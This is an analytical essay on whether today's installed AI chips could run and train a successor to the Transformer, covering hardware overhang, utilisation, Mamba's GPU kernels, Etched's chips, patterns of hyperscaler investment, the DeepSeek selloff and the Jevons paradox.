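The bottom row would require every chip owner to stop all other AI work, so the upper two rows are more realistic. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. The five developers with the most compute probably used less than half between them. The multiples also somewhat overstate the gain over current training runs, because they are relative to Grok 4, which dates from 2025. If the usual growth continued, the largest unpublished runs of late 2026 are up to ten times bigger than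 Grok 4's.

Running copies depends on how the system learned. If Anyone Builds It's *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, a page from the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book, points out that when training ends, the hardware becomes free to run large numbers of fast AIs. By the rules used earlier, training takes about three times as much computation per token as running the model. Chips that trained a model on $D$ tokens in time $T$ can therefore process $3D$ tokens in the next period of the same length, if they work equally efficiently. If each copy processes $r$ tokens per second, the number of copies is

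$$\frac{3D}{rT}$$

If training uses 100 trillion tokens and takes 100 days, and each copy runs at 10 tokens per second, the result is 3.5 million copies. Chips usually do much less computation per second during inference than during training, so a tenth of that may be more realistic, which is still 350,000 copies.

A successor that learned from as little data as a person would leave a much smaller overhang. If it trained on the same chips for the same 100 days but made a single pass through 200 million tokens (Patel's estimate of what a person takes in by adulthood), it would do far more computation per token. By the same formula, the chips could then run only seven copies. Repeated passes or simulated practice would raise the number of copies. People who hope for both human-like data efficiency and millions of copies are therefore also assuming, like Byrnes, that the new method does little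 computation per token.

The book's website discusses the overhang in reply to people who want to develop AI quickly so that no spare hardware builds up. According to the page, Sam Altman gave this reason in 2023 and then rushed to build much more hardware. The page also argues that going fast wouldn't prevent a sudden jump, because an AI that needed a large share of the world's chips might discover new algorithms and chip designs that soon led to a thousand smarter-than-human AIs. If the algorithms were enough without the new chip designs, the AI would have found a way to run superintelligence on today's chips.

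The best evidence on how much computation experiments need is *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), by Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He listed 36 innovations used in pre-training Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much computation their developers had used to create each one. About half would still have been possible if developers had been limited to eight H100s, or to the amount of computation used to train GPT-2. The mid-2026 stock of chips equals nearly four million groups of eight H100s.

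This suggests that today's chips could probably handle the experiments. The estimates leave out most failed attempts, though, and among innovations that used significant resources, the amount needed about doubled each year. A method whose gain grows with scale might also look useless on eight H100s. Even so, today's chips leave plenty of room for larger tests. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that a laboratory with one million H100-equivalents could do dozens of GPT-4-sized training runs at the same time.

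More chips don't always mean faster discovery, though. Sandberg argues in the post that 10,000 researchers working for one year probably can't beat 1,000 working for ten, because each experiment has to wait for the results of the last. Four million small clusters could try a huge number of ideas at once, but they couldn't do much to shorten a chain of twenty experiments that each took a month.

### Dettmers and Fu on how much more chips can do

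In December 2025, two specialists in making AI run efficiently disagreed about whether hardware is reaching its limits. Tim Dettmers of Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI argued in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* that people who expect superintelligence forget that computation is physical. Chips spend much of their time and energy moving data, which gets harder as memory grows. In his view, GPU performance relative to cost stopped improving much around 2018, and later gains came mostly from one-time changes, such as arithmetic with shorter numbers. Because steady improvements in AI take exponentially growing resources, he expected progress from scaling to run out soon.

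Dan Fu, who leads low-level GPU software at the cloud company Together AI, replied with *Yes, AGI Can Happen*. Together AI's summary of his argument, *Research POV* (2025), reports that state-of-the-art training runs such as DeepSeek-V3's often reach only about 20% of the chips' peak speed, and that inference is often below 10%. Fu thinks better software, models designed to suit the hardware, and training with 4-bit numbers could recover much of the unused speed. He also points out that the models of 2025 had trained on older chips, so clusters of more than 100,000 of the newest ones had hardly begun to show their effect.

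By Fu's figures, software that raised training from 20% to 40% of peak would double what the installed chips can do, and even perfect software would gain at most a factor of five. The training figures in the table above already assume 40%, so at today's typical utilisation they would be about half as large. Inference has more room for improvement, but much of the waste there comes from waiting for memory, as Shazeer's formula for attention shows, and software alone can't remove it. A new architecture could, but its gain would then partly overlap with Fu's unused capacity, so multiplying the two would count the overlap twice.

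The figures on agentic inference since then fit parts of both positions. An eightfold improvement from H200 to GB300 is hard to reconcile with the idea that GPUs no longer improve in any way that matters. But according to the Russian report, Epoch expects only about a 2.2-fold improvement from the next step, to Nvidia's Vera Rubin, because the jump to the GB300's generation was unusually large. That is roughly what one would expect from Dettmers's account of one-time features.

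The dispute matters less for chips already installed than for future ones. Even if Dettmers is right that chips will hardly improve, the installed chips would still have all the capacity Fu describes. If chips did stop improving, today's would also take longer to become obsolete.

### What a gain as big as the Transformer's is worth in years

Developers have been getting large increases in training compute every year without a new architecture. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) puts the growth at four to five times a year since 2010 for notable models. For frontier language models since 2020, Epoch AI gives about five times, with a 90% interval from four to six. If compute grows by a factor $g$ each year, a gain of $G$ is worth

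$$t=\frac{\ln G}{\ln g}$$

years of growth. For the Transformer's estimated gains this gives:

| Growth per year | Gain of 77 | Gain of 352 |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 3.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 5-fold | 2.7 years | 3.6 years |
| 6-fold | 2.4 years | 3.3 years |
| 2.6-fold (the whole chip stock) | 4.5 years | 6.1 years |

So a breakthrough as big as the Transformer would achieve what about three years of rising budgets would have achieved anyway. Whether that makes today's chips sufficient depends on how much compute superintelligence would need with existing methods. If it needed 1,000 times Grok 4's compute, growth in compute would take 4.3 years to reach that level. A 352-fold efficiency gain would cut the requirement to about three times Grok 4's compute, which one large data centre could supply within 100 days. If it needed a billion times Grok 4's compute, the same gain would shorten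 the wait from about 13 years to 9, and today's chips would not be enough however they were used.

The gain would equal more years of compute growth if that growth slowed. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the world has, which can't go on for long. If they hold 20% of the total and quadruple their compute every year while the total triples, they will have about 80% within five years. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's. If it grew 2.6-fold a year, a 352-fold gain would equal six years of growth.

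### How long today's chips will matter

New chips arrive so quickly that those already installed soon become a small part of the total. If the total keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, the chips installed by mid-2026 will make up the following shares of it, even if none of them wear out. The right-hand column assumes much slower growth.

| Years after mid-2026 | Growth of 2.6-fold a year | Growth of 1.5-fold a year |
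|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 67% |
| 2 | 15% | 44% |
| 3 | 6% | 30% |
| 5 | 0.8% | 13% |

If the chance that something replaces the Transformer is roughly 9% a year, as estimated in the previous section, the chance that it happens within two years is only 17%. A replacement within ten years is more likely than not, but by then most of today's chips will be out of service.

The claim is easier to defend if "today's chips" means whatever is installed when the breakthrough comes. After three years of 2.6-fold annual growth, that would be about 18 times the mid-2026 stock. The claim would then be only that no further build-out is necessary after the breakthrough, which is what Shulman and Sandberg meant by an overhang. It would also be less surprising, because most of the hardware would have come from a build-out that is unnecessary if the original claim is true.

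### If the gain depends on scale

The calculations so far treat the successor's gain as a fixed number. If the gain instead grows with compute, as the Transformer's apparently did, today's large data centres make a sudden jump more likely. When the Transformer appeared in 2017, training runs used so little compute that most of its eventual advantage was still years away. A successor found now could go from a small test to a frontier-sized run in months.

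Take a successor whose advantage in the exponent is the same as the Transformer's over the LSTM, and suppose that the two curves cross at 10^22 FLOP. By the earlier formula, its gain at Grok 4's compute would be

$$\left(\frac{5\times10^{26}}{10^{22}}\right)^{0.33}\approx 35$$

The gain is how many times as much compute a Transformer would need to match the new architecture. If somebody could use the world's whole stock of chips for a year, compute would increase 760-fold and the gain would also rise ninefold, to about 300.

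With a fixed stock of chips, though, the gain would stop growing. While training budgets grow fivefold a year, the advantage of a method like this over the Transformer grows another 70% a year without any new ideas. Without more chips, further progress would have to come from better use of the existing ones or from new inventions. Forethought estimates that constant compute might halve the speed of algorithmic progress, including progress of both these kinds. If the initial jump fell short of superintelligence by a factor of two or three, better software could probably make up the difference. If it fell short by a factor of a hundred, developers would most likely have to buy more chips or find another breakthrough.

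## Whether a new architecture would run well on existing chips

Counting chips in H100-equivalents assumes that a successor to the Transformer could use their speed. An AI chip gets close to its peak speed only when it multiplies large tables of numbers, and on other work it can run at less than a hundredth of that speed. The installed chips would therefore be far less useful for an architecture that needed a different kind of computation.

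### Waiting for memory

A chip keeps a model's parameters in a large memory beside the processor and has to move them across before it can calculate with them. A program's arithmetic intensity is the number of operations it does for each byte it moves:

$$I=\frac{\text{FLOP}}{\text{bytes moved}}$$

An H100 can do about 10^15 FLOP per second and read 3.35 terabytes per second, so a computation needs an intensity of about 300 operations per byte to keep the chip busy. Multiplying two tables with $n$ rows and $n$ columns takes about $2n^3$ operations but moves only $3n^2$ numbers. At two bytes per number, the intensity is $n/3$, or about 1,365 for $n=4{,}096$. Multiplying one such table by a single list of numbers takes $2n^2$ operations and moves about $n^2$ numbers, so the intensity is only about 1.

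To write each token for a single user, an H100 running a model with 30 billion two-byte parameters has to read 60 GB from memory, which takes 18 milliseconds. The 60 billion operations take only 0.06 milliseconds, so the chip's arithmetic units are idle 99.7% of the time. With 100 users at once, the chip still reads the parameters only once for each step, and the arithmetic rises to 6 milliseconds. It would take about 300 users to keep the arithmetic units fully occupied, even ignoring the KV caches. When the model reads a 2,000-token prompt, all the tokens share one pass over the parameters, so arithmetic becomes the limit.

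A system that Amazon introduced in December 2026 shows how much the waiting slows a chip down. Computertrends' *Amazon představil Trainium3SR* reports that Amazon's Ergo model generates just over 400 tokens per second on the company's Trainium3 chip, and up to 2,200 when a second chip takes over generation and keeps the parameters in fast on-chip memory. The Korea Times' *Amazon unveils new open-weight AI model, faster chip at annual conference* (2026) explains that this memory is small, so the model has to be split across a group of chips. These are Amazon's own figures, but a fivefold gain from faster memory is about what one would expect from the arithmetic.

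The Transformer suits existing chips because it processes all positions of a training text together, so nearly all of its work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. GPUs have special matrix units for this. According to the chip start-up Etched, these units take up only about 3% of an H100's transistors, yet they provide most of its speed. Without them, an H100 does about 67 trillion 32-bit operations per second, roughly a fifteenth of its usual peak. An architecture that couldn't use the matrix units would start with that disadvantage in speed.

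### How poor utilisation cancels a gain

A compute-equivalent gain counts FLOP, but a developer with a fixed stock of chips cares about chip time. If a new method has a gain of $G$ in FLOP and runs at utilisation $u_{\text{new}}$, where the old one ran at $u_{\text{old}}$, the gain in chip time is

$$G\times\frac{u_{\text{new}}}{u_{\text{old}}}$$

With 40% as the normal utilisation, this gives:

| Gain in FLOP | New method also at 40% | At 10% | At 2% |
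|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 25 | 5 |
| 352 (the Transformer's estimated gain at 2023 budgets) | 352 | 88 | 18 |

A hundredfold gain at a twentieth of the normal utilisation leaves a fivefold gain, about what one year's growth in training budgets provides. A tenfold gain would look like a loss, so most researchers would drop the method. But utilisation can improve. If engineers later raised the hundredfold method's utilisation to 40%, the same chips would run it 20 times faster, without any further advance in the method itself.

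### The hardware lottery

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) uses its title for cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Its main example is deep neural networks. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors handled instructions one at a time and were badly suited to multiplying large tables of numbers. Researchers later adopted GPUs, which companies had developed for graphics. In 2012, a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team solved the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

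The same chips can also slow the development of ideas that don't suit them. Capsule networks, a design for recognising objects from different angles, ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and on Google's TPUs, because they relied on operations other than large matrix multiplications. Nobody knows whether they would have become important on better-suited hardware, and Hooker admits that such counterfactuals are hard to test. She estimates that developing a new generation of chip takes $30–80 million and two to three years, so few people will build one to test an idea.

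Researchers test nearly everything on GPUs, so they are much more likely to find a successor to the Transformer that suits GPUs than one that doesn't. Anyone who announces a large measured gain will probably have measured it on the kind of chip already installed, so the condition about chip fit is easier to meet than it looks. But researchers may overlook a better method that suits GPUs badly, which makes them less likely to find a successor at all. The lottery therefore moves much of the risk from the fourth of the five conditions to the first.

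*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) suggests that hardware built for Transformers might hold back ideas such as text diffusion. Recurrent networks are a better test of this, because text diffusion usually runs on a Transformer and already suits GPUs quite well.

### How Mamba became faster on the same chips

Early state-space models updated their hidden state by the same rule at every token, so engineers could process a whole text in parallel with a convolution, an operation that applies one fixed pattern of weights along the text. Mamba made the rule depend on the current token so that the model could keep important words and ignore filler. The convolution no longer worked, and the model seemed to need to process tokens one at a time, like an LSTM.

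*Mamba* (2023) avoids this with a method called a parallel scan. Write one update as $h_t=a_th_{t-1}+b_t$. Two updates in a row give

$$h_2=a_2a_1\,h_0+(a_2b_1+b_2)$$

which has the same form as a single update. A chip can therefore combine the updates in pairs, like the card shuffles described earlier, and cover 1,000 tokens in about ten rounds. An LSTM's update is nonlinear and doesn't collapse in this way.

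The other obstacle was that the hidden state is many times larger than a layer's input or output, so moving it in and out of the chip's main memory would take most of the time. Mamba's software loads the small inputs into the fast memory on the chip, does the whole scan there and writes back only the output. During training, it recomputes the intermediate states when needed instead of storing them. *Technologies on Effectiveness and Efficiency* (2025), a survey of state-space models, puts the resulting speed-up at 20 to 40 times.

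Even so, a scan can't use the matrix units. *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025) says the token-dependent rule "solved an expressivity problem and created a hardware problem." Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, solved most of the hardware problem with Mamba-2, using the equivalence shown earlier between a recurrence and a form of attention that discounts older tokens. The attention form suits the chip much better than the recurrence does, but its arithmetic grows with the square of the text's length, whereas the recurrence needs little arithmetic.

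Mamba-2 combines the attention form and the recurrence by cutting the text into chunks. Within each chunk it uses the attention form, which consists of matrix multiplications. It then condenses each chunk into a state and uses the recurrence to pass the states from chunk to chunk. Another matrix multiplication adds information from the earlier text to each chunk's output. For 16,000 tokens in chunks of 128, the model makes about a million comparisons within chunks, against 128 million for full attention, and the recurrence takes 125 steps instead of 16,000.

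The new algorithm ran two to eight times as fast as Mamba's scan and allowed a hidden state eight times as large with little slowdown. Compared with ordinary attention using FlashAttention-2, it was slower on shorter texts, equally fast at about 2,000 tokens, and six times as fast at 16,000. These figures are only for the operation that moves information between positions, so a whole model gains less.

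Dao and Gu also had to change the model to suit the chip, and part of the speedup came from that change. Mamba's state has a separate forgetting rate for each dimension, while Mamba-2 uses one rate for all of them. Dao and Gu say this slightly reduces the model's expressive power but makes training much faster. In their tests, Mamba-2 reached a lower perplexity than Mamba for the same training time.

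Kimi Linear (2025) reversed part of that choice. Its main mechanism again gives each dimension of the key its own forgetting rate. Software written for a single rate wasn't enough, so the team developed a new chunked algorithm and published its own kernels, the small programs that carry out one operation on a GPU. Other designs can reuse existing work, as *Swimba* (2026) does by building on Mamba-2's chunked operation.

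The Mamba papers are encouraging for the claim about today's chips. The second came only about six months after the first and made the same GPUs several times as fast at a similar computation. But both papers relied on the update being linear, and a successor's update might not be. Even linear designs still need work, as Sun's complaint about idle GPUs shows.

### Methods that suit GPUs badly

In a sparse network, most parameters are zero. If 90% are zero, the network needs only a tenth of the arithmetic, but it may not run any faster on existing chips. When the zeros are scattered, the matrix units multiply by them anyway. Ordinary operations could skip the zeros, but at a fifteenth of the speed they would take about 1.5 times as long as the matrix units take to multiply by every parameter. Mixture of experts avoids this problem by leaving out whole blocks of parameters, and the remaining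 blocks still form large matrix multiplications.

If every copy of a system constantly updates its parameters as it learns from its own work, the separate sets take up more memory, and a server can no longer read one set for many users. For the 30-billion-parameter model, an H100 would then generate at most about 56 tokens per second in total, compared with up to 5,600 if 100 users shared the parameters. Giving each copy a small add-on set of parameters would avoid most of this loss, if that set could hold enough of what the copy learned.

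In *Hardware Hedging Scaling Risks*, Gwern discusses what may be the worst case, in which training becomes highly serial. Companies are building data centres of up to about a million GPUs on the assumption that training will stay parallel. Their investment would be safe if training came to rely on search, with the model exploring many possible solutions, because separate searches can run side by side. But training might become serial if a new optimiser learned from much less data but was hard to split across machines, if a recurrent architecture had no parallel form, or if the best training consisted of billions of small updates, each depending on the last.

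In that case, a training run might use a few dozen or a hundred GPUs, and adding more would slow it down because they would have to wait for each other. Gwern imagines a special chip that completes a training step in 1 millisecond where the best GPU takes 50. In half a year, the special chip would complete about 16 billion steps, which would take the GPU 25 years.

The post names Cerebras, which makes a single giant chip from a whole silicon wafer, as the obvious hedge. It cites the company's marketing figures for one scientific calculation, which took 28 microseconds per step against about 2,000 on a cluster of ordinary processors. The post calls this more than 200 times as fast, but the figures give a factor of about 70. Gwern puts the probability of a serial regime below 25%. In such a regime, GPUs would still have some value, because they could run many copies of a model trained on serial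 chips. The installed chips would be enough to run a superintelligence but not to train it in any reasonable time.

Byrnes is less worried. Asked whether his brain-like successor would need new hardware, he replied that GPUs wouldn't be ideal but would run it well enough after some software work. He expects researchers to do that work early, while the method still looks unimpressive. He also notes that GPUs were originally made for graphics and already run many algorithms that aren't deep neural networks. Another participant in the discussion agreed that it should be possible to adapt the method to GPUs, but thought that working out how might take years if its original form was very inefficient.

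GPUs can run an algorithm without running it fast, but Byrnes's scenario leaves a lot of room for inefficiency. By the earlier estimate, 1,000 H100s running at 40% of their peak could do twenty years of a brain's computation in 18 days. At 2%, they would need about a year, or 20,000 chips could do it in 18 days if the work could be split among them. His reply is much weaker for a successor that needs most of the world's chips, and it doesn't address the serial case, where adding chips can't make up for slow steps.

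### Chips built only for Transformers

GPUs can at least be reprogrammed for a new architecture, unlike some specialized chips. In 2024, Etched announced a chip called Sohu that could run only Transformers, and only for inference. Leaving out the circuits for everything else made room for more arithmetic units, and the company claimed that a server with eight Sohus would replace 160 Nvidia H100 GPUs. Etched also wrote that its chips would be "useless" if another architecture replaced the Transformer.

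Such chips would also make it harder for a successor to replace the Transformer in the first place. According to the company, one Sohu does the work of 20 H100s. If the two chips cost the same, a successor running on H100s would have to be 20 times cheaper to run than a Transformer on the same GPUs to match a Transformer on Sohu. A successor with a tenfold advantage on GPUs would still cost more to run than a Transformer on Sohu, despite being the better design.

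Etched has since moved away from this bet, by its own account. When it came out of stealth in June 2026, Etched (2026) announced a working chip, over $1 billion in signed contracts and systems already running Mamba as well as models such as Llama and DeepSeek. It gave no speeds, so the hardware may run Mamba much less efficiently than a Transformer. A chip limited to standard attention would have been hard to sell because hybrids are among the leading models.

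The company shipped its first rack in July 2026 to the trading firm Jane Street, which then led a $700 million funding round at a valuation of $21 billion, according to *AI chip start-up Etched raises $700m at $21bn valuation* (2026). In October, Infobae's *Etched evalúa ofertas que la valúan hasta en 50.000 millones de dólares* (2026) cited a TechCrunch report of early offers valuing the company at $40–50 billion. Infobae still describes Sohu as a Transformer-only chip, which seems inconsistent with the June announcement.

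Other chip makers now promote flexibility as protection against a change of architecture. The Dutch start-up EUCLYD tested its first programmable inference chip in 2026 and says the chip is as efficient as a fixed-function one, according to IO+'s *EUCLYD takes aim at Nvidia with 100x more efficient AI chip* (2026). EUCLYD doesn't plan full production until 2028, so the claim is untested at scale. Nearly all installed AI chips are GPUs or programmable chips from companies such as Google and Amazon, so a successor architecture found in the next year or two would have to run mostly on those.

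## Whether chip investment follows a single breakthrough

A successor to the Transformer could either reduce or increase orders for new chips, and companies' reactions to past breakthroughs give some indication of which is more likely. A popular view is that investment in AI chips follows single discoveries. If so, spending and training compute should have grown faster within about two years of each discovery. Two years is a reasonable window because Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that a gigawatt data centre takes 2.1 years to build. Any discovery that was not followed by faster growth counts against the view.

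Of four events that people often name, only the launch of ChatGPT clearly fits the pattern of chip investment following a single breakthrough, and ChatGPT was more a new product than a new method.

### From AlexNet to reasoning models

AlexNet, a neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, persuaded many researchers that deep learning worked. But *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022) finds that growth in training compute sped up around 2010, when the doubling time fell from 18 months to six. The study covers just over 100 systems from seven decades, so a break in 2012 would be hard to distinguish from one in 2010. Spending on chips was slower to rise. In the year to January 2016, Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $339 million, only 7% more than the year before.

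Growth in the compute used to train frontier models slowed after the Transformer appeared in June 2017. Epoch AI found that training compute for models among the ten largest at release grew 5.3-fold a year from 2010 to May 2024, but only 4.2-fold a year after 2018. The second figure excludes two game-playing systems that used exceptional amounts of compute, and the slowdown could have begun at any time between late 2016 and mid-2019. Training compute for language models grew 9.5-fold a year in the seven years after the Transformer, though growth for the largest ones slowed to about fivefold a year once they caught up with the rest of the field in 2020. The Transformer may therefore have drawn compute towards language without speeding up growth in the total, but Epoch AI has too little data on earlier language models to check this.

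It tentatively attributes the slowdown to a small hardware overhang. Until about 2018, experiments used little of the hardware that already existed, so developers could expand them quickly. Runs above about 10^22 FLOP required buying large dedicated clusters.

Nvidia's quarterly results show what customers paid for data-centre products:

| Quarter ending in October | Data-centre revenue | Change on a year earlier |
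|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $0.24 billion | +193% |
| 2017 | $0.50 billion | +109% |
| 2018 | $0.79 billion | +58% |
| 2019 | $0.73 billion | −8% |
| 2020 | $1.9 billion | +162% |
| 2021 | $2.9 billion | +55% |
| 2022 | $3.8 billion | +31% |
| 2023 | $14.5 billion | +279% |
| 2024 | $30.8 billion | +112% |
| 2025 | $51.2 billion | +66% |
| 2026 | $107.6 billion | +110% |

Growth slowed every year from 2016 to 2019, so the Transformer brought no visible acceleration in the two years after it appeared. Part of the jump in 2020 came from Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, a networking company.

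An analyst at Synergy Research Group told CIO Dive that spending by the largest data-centre operators had "ballooned" since ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022. Yet the largest training runs stayed close to their old trend. If training compute had grown four to five times a year from GPT-3's level in 2020, it would have reached 1–3 × 10^25 FLOP by March 2023. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released that month, used 2 × 10^25. The new money seems to have gone mostly into letting more companies train models and more people use them. ChatGPT ran on a fine-tuned Transformer, an architecture that was already five years old. Chip buyers mainly learned how many people wanted to use such a model.

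Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in September 2024, sped up progress. *Trends in AI* reports that the best score on Epoch's index of capabilities has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that don't reason. But training compute for frontier language models kept growing about fivefold a year, as it had since 2020, and Nvidia's revenue growth slowed before picking up again in 2026. If construction takes two years, the later increase in growth could be a delayed response to reasoning models and the agents built on them. Reasoning models are therefore weaker evidence than the Transformer against the view that chip investment follows a single breakthrough.

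The test counts against the idea that each discovery sets off its own wave of investment, but not against the idea that steady investment needs a supply of discoveries. Spending might have fallen if reasoning models hadn't appeared, and a trend that continued as before can't show whether it would have.

### Spending in 2025 and 2026

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on capital expenditure (capex) in 2025. After their first-quarter results, they planned about $725 billion for 2026, according to a Financial Times count reported by Tom's Hardware. Amazon later raised its plan to about $220 billion, Fortune reported in July, and Alphabet raised its plan to $195–205 billion, according to SiliconANGLE. These totals include offices and warehouses, but most of the increase is for AI. The four companies' capex was $23.8 billion in 2015, $94.2 billion in 2020 and $224 billion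 in 2024, according to Voronoi, a data graphics site.

Companies define capex differently, so Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* uses their financial filings to build a consistent series. With Oracle included, spending has grown 70% a year since GPT-4. At that pace, it would reach $770 billion in 2026, somewhat more than company statements and analysts suggested. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the companies spent $156.1 billion in the first quarter, compared with the $155.1 billion expected from the trend. If the trend continues, spending would exceed $1 trillion in 2027.

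Estimated chip spending has grown at almost the same rate as capex. The computing power of chips sold per quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and *Trends in AI* puts the improvement in performance per dollar at 49% a year. Dividing 2.5 by 1.49 gives growth in chip spending of about 68% a year.

Nvidia's latest results cover the quarter to 25 October 2026. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that $60.1 billion of the data-centre revenue came from the largest cloud and internet companies, 71% more than a year earlier. Other customers, such as smaller AI clouds and industrial companies, spent $47.5 billion, nearly three times as much as a year earlier. Nvidia expects total revenue of about $130 billion in the next quarter, excluding any data-centre processors sold to China.

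### Other reasons to buy chips

One alternative explanation is that developers can predict the gains from more compute. Scaling laws let them estimate a larger model's loss before training it, so they can plan a bigger run without waiting for a discovery. This fits the steady growth of training compute. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* that the cost of the largest training runs had risen 2.4-fold a year since 2016. *Trends in AI* now puts the increase at 3.5-fold a year. That increase, multiplied by the improvement in performance per dollar, accounts for all of the fivefold annual growth in compute, and most of the growth comes from extra spending. But developers who can predict a model's loss may not be able to predict whether it will be profitable.

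Companies also need chips to run models, and agents add to that demand because a single task can take many steps. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents has recently been doubling about every month. These researchers are an unusual group and don't pay for their use, so the figure is better evidence of how fast use can grow than of growth in the wider market.

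Revenue already earned explains the spending less well. Synergy Research Group's *Justifying the Explosive Growth in Hyperscale CAPEX* (2025) found that capex rose 72% in a year, while these companies' total revenue had been growing by about 10% annually. That comparison is somewhat unfair because total revenue includes old businesses such as Amazon's shops. Still, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June 2026 that the five largest spenders were on course to invest more in the third quarter than their operations would bring in. They must be relying on revenue they expect later.

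Rivalry gives companies a reason to invest even when the expected return looks poor. Suppose a company expects to lose $20 billion on a data centre but thinks that without it, rivals would take $50 billion worth of its existing business. It is then better off building. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, made a similar argument in July 2024, telling investors that the risk of investing too little was dramatically greater than the risk of investing too much. If each company reasons this way, they can all keep spending even if none has made a discovery.

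Supply limits affect the timing of chip investment. NVIDIA (2025) quoted its chief executive as saying that cloud GPUs had sold out, and a customer who can't get chips this year may buy them next year. The company's commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the three months to October 2026, mainly because of multi-year memory contracts. Power is another constraint, since AI data centres can already draw about as much as New York State does at its peak. These limits spread the effect of a discovery over years, so a sudden change in demand would look like a steady trend.

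These explanations can all be true at once. Predictable scaling fits the training data best, while the jump in 2023 looks more like a response to demand and rivalry. Nobody seems to have worked out how much each contributed.

### The build-out as one bet on scaling

A more serious version of the single-breakthrough view holds that all chip investment since 2023 is one very large bet that bigger Transformers will keep getting better. This version doesn't require investment to jump after each new discovery.

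In Lockwood's insider account, the race to build larger machines began after GPT-4, perhaps the first model to show that scaling laws held at the scale of chips and data needed for impressive results. The Wisconsin site for one of Microsoft's giant training clusters was bought in mid-2023, and the cluster was due for completion in 2026. In the meantime, the far larger GPT-4.5 disappointed, and OpenAI withdrew it within months. A reasoning model that had probably needed a smaller machine impressed people more. Lockwood thinks the giant clusters went ahead mostly because of sunk costs, and he doubts that companies can justify another generation of them.

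The concentration of spending supports this view. Analysts' forecasts collected by S&P Global (2026) imply that five companies will account for 52% of capital spending in the S&P 500 by 2028, up from 13% in 2020. Their projects would all be in trouble at once if larger models stopped paying off.

But sunk cost can't explain new orders. Companies have ordered far more chips since GPT-4.5 failed than they had ordered by then. Nvidia's sales are now growing fastest among customers outside the biggest cloud companies, although some of those customers rent their chips to the same AI developers. A cluster designed for one giant training run can also serve users or train many smaller models. The build-out therefore seems better described as a bet that people will pay for a lot of AI computation. Scaling the Transformer is a large part of that bet, but most of the chips would still be useful with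 a different architecture.

### The DeepSeek episode

In January 2025, investors briefly acted as if cheaper AI would reduce demand for chips. DeepSeek had published its V3 model a month earlier and reported that the final training run took 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections that Nvidia made for China. At an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour, that came to $5.576 million. On 20 January, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, whose parameters anyone could download. DeepSeek claimed R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek's app soon became the top free app in Apple's US store.

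On Monday 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell 17% and the company lost about $590 billion in market value, then the largest one-day loss for any company.

Many people compared the $5.576 million with the billions that American companies were investing. But DeepSeek said in its report that the figure excludes earlier research and failed experiments, and it also excludes wages and the price of buying the cluster. V3's efficiency was still impressive. It uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which takes about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a sixth of the estimate for GPT-4, which came out 21 months earlier. If the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated, it should fall about sixfold in 21 months. V3 was also better than GPT-4, so DeepSeek was probably ahead of the trend, but not by as much as the headlines implied.

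Investors' other worries also contributed to the 17% fall. DeepSeek showed that a Chinese company could get close to the frontier with restricted chips, which threatened the profits of American AI developers and might have led the US government to tighten its export rules.

Nvidia's shares rose about 9% the next day. They did not fully recover until June, partly because new US tariffs had pushed down the whole market in April. By the end of June they had set a record.

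There is little sign that DeepSeek's efficiency reduced chip orders. Voronoi lists projected 2025 spending of $315 billion for the four largest buyers, up from $224 billion in 2024, and they ended up spending about $410 billion. Growth in Nvidia's data-centre revenue did slow, to 56% in the quarter to July 2025, but US restrictions had by then stopped sales of its main chip for China. These figures can't show what companies would have spent without DeepSeek's efficiency gains.

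### The rebound effect

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, answered the fall by citing the Jevons paradox. In 1865, the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because they made steam power worthwhile for more purposes. Microsoft sells computing, so Nadella had an interest in arguing that more efficient AI would increase demand for it, but he would be right if the use of AI grew by a larger factor than its efficiency.

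Let $p$ be the cost of one unit of capability, for instance one completed programming task, and let $Q$ be the number of units people buy. If the elasticity of demand is a constant $\varepsilon$, then

$$Q\propto p^{-\varepsilon},\qquad \text{spending}=pQ\propto p^{\,1-\varepsilon}$$

When the cost falls by a factor of $k$, spending therefore changes by a factor of

$$k^{\,\varepsilon-1}$$

People buy more units when the cost falls, but they spend more only if the elasticity is above 1. The table shows the change in spending for a tenfold fall in cost and for a fall as large as the Transformer's estimated gain at 2023 budgets.

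| Elasticity | Cost falls 10-fold | Cost falls 352-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Spending halves (0.5 times) | 0.17 times |
| 1 | No change | No change |
| 1.5 | 3.2 times | 19 times |

The larger the breakthrough, the more it matters whether it raises or lowers chip sales. With the same 352-fold gain, chip makers could sell 19 times as much or lose five sixths of their sales.

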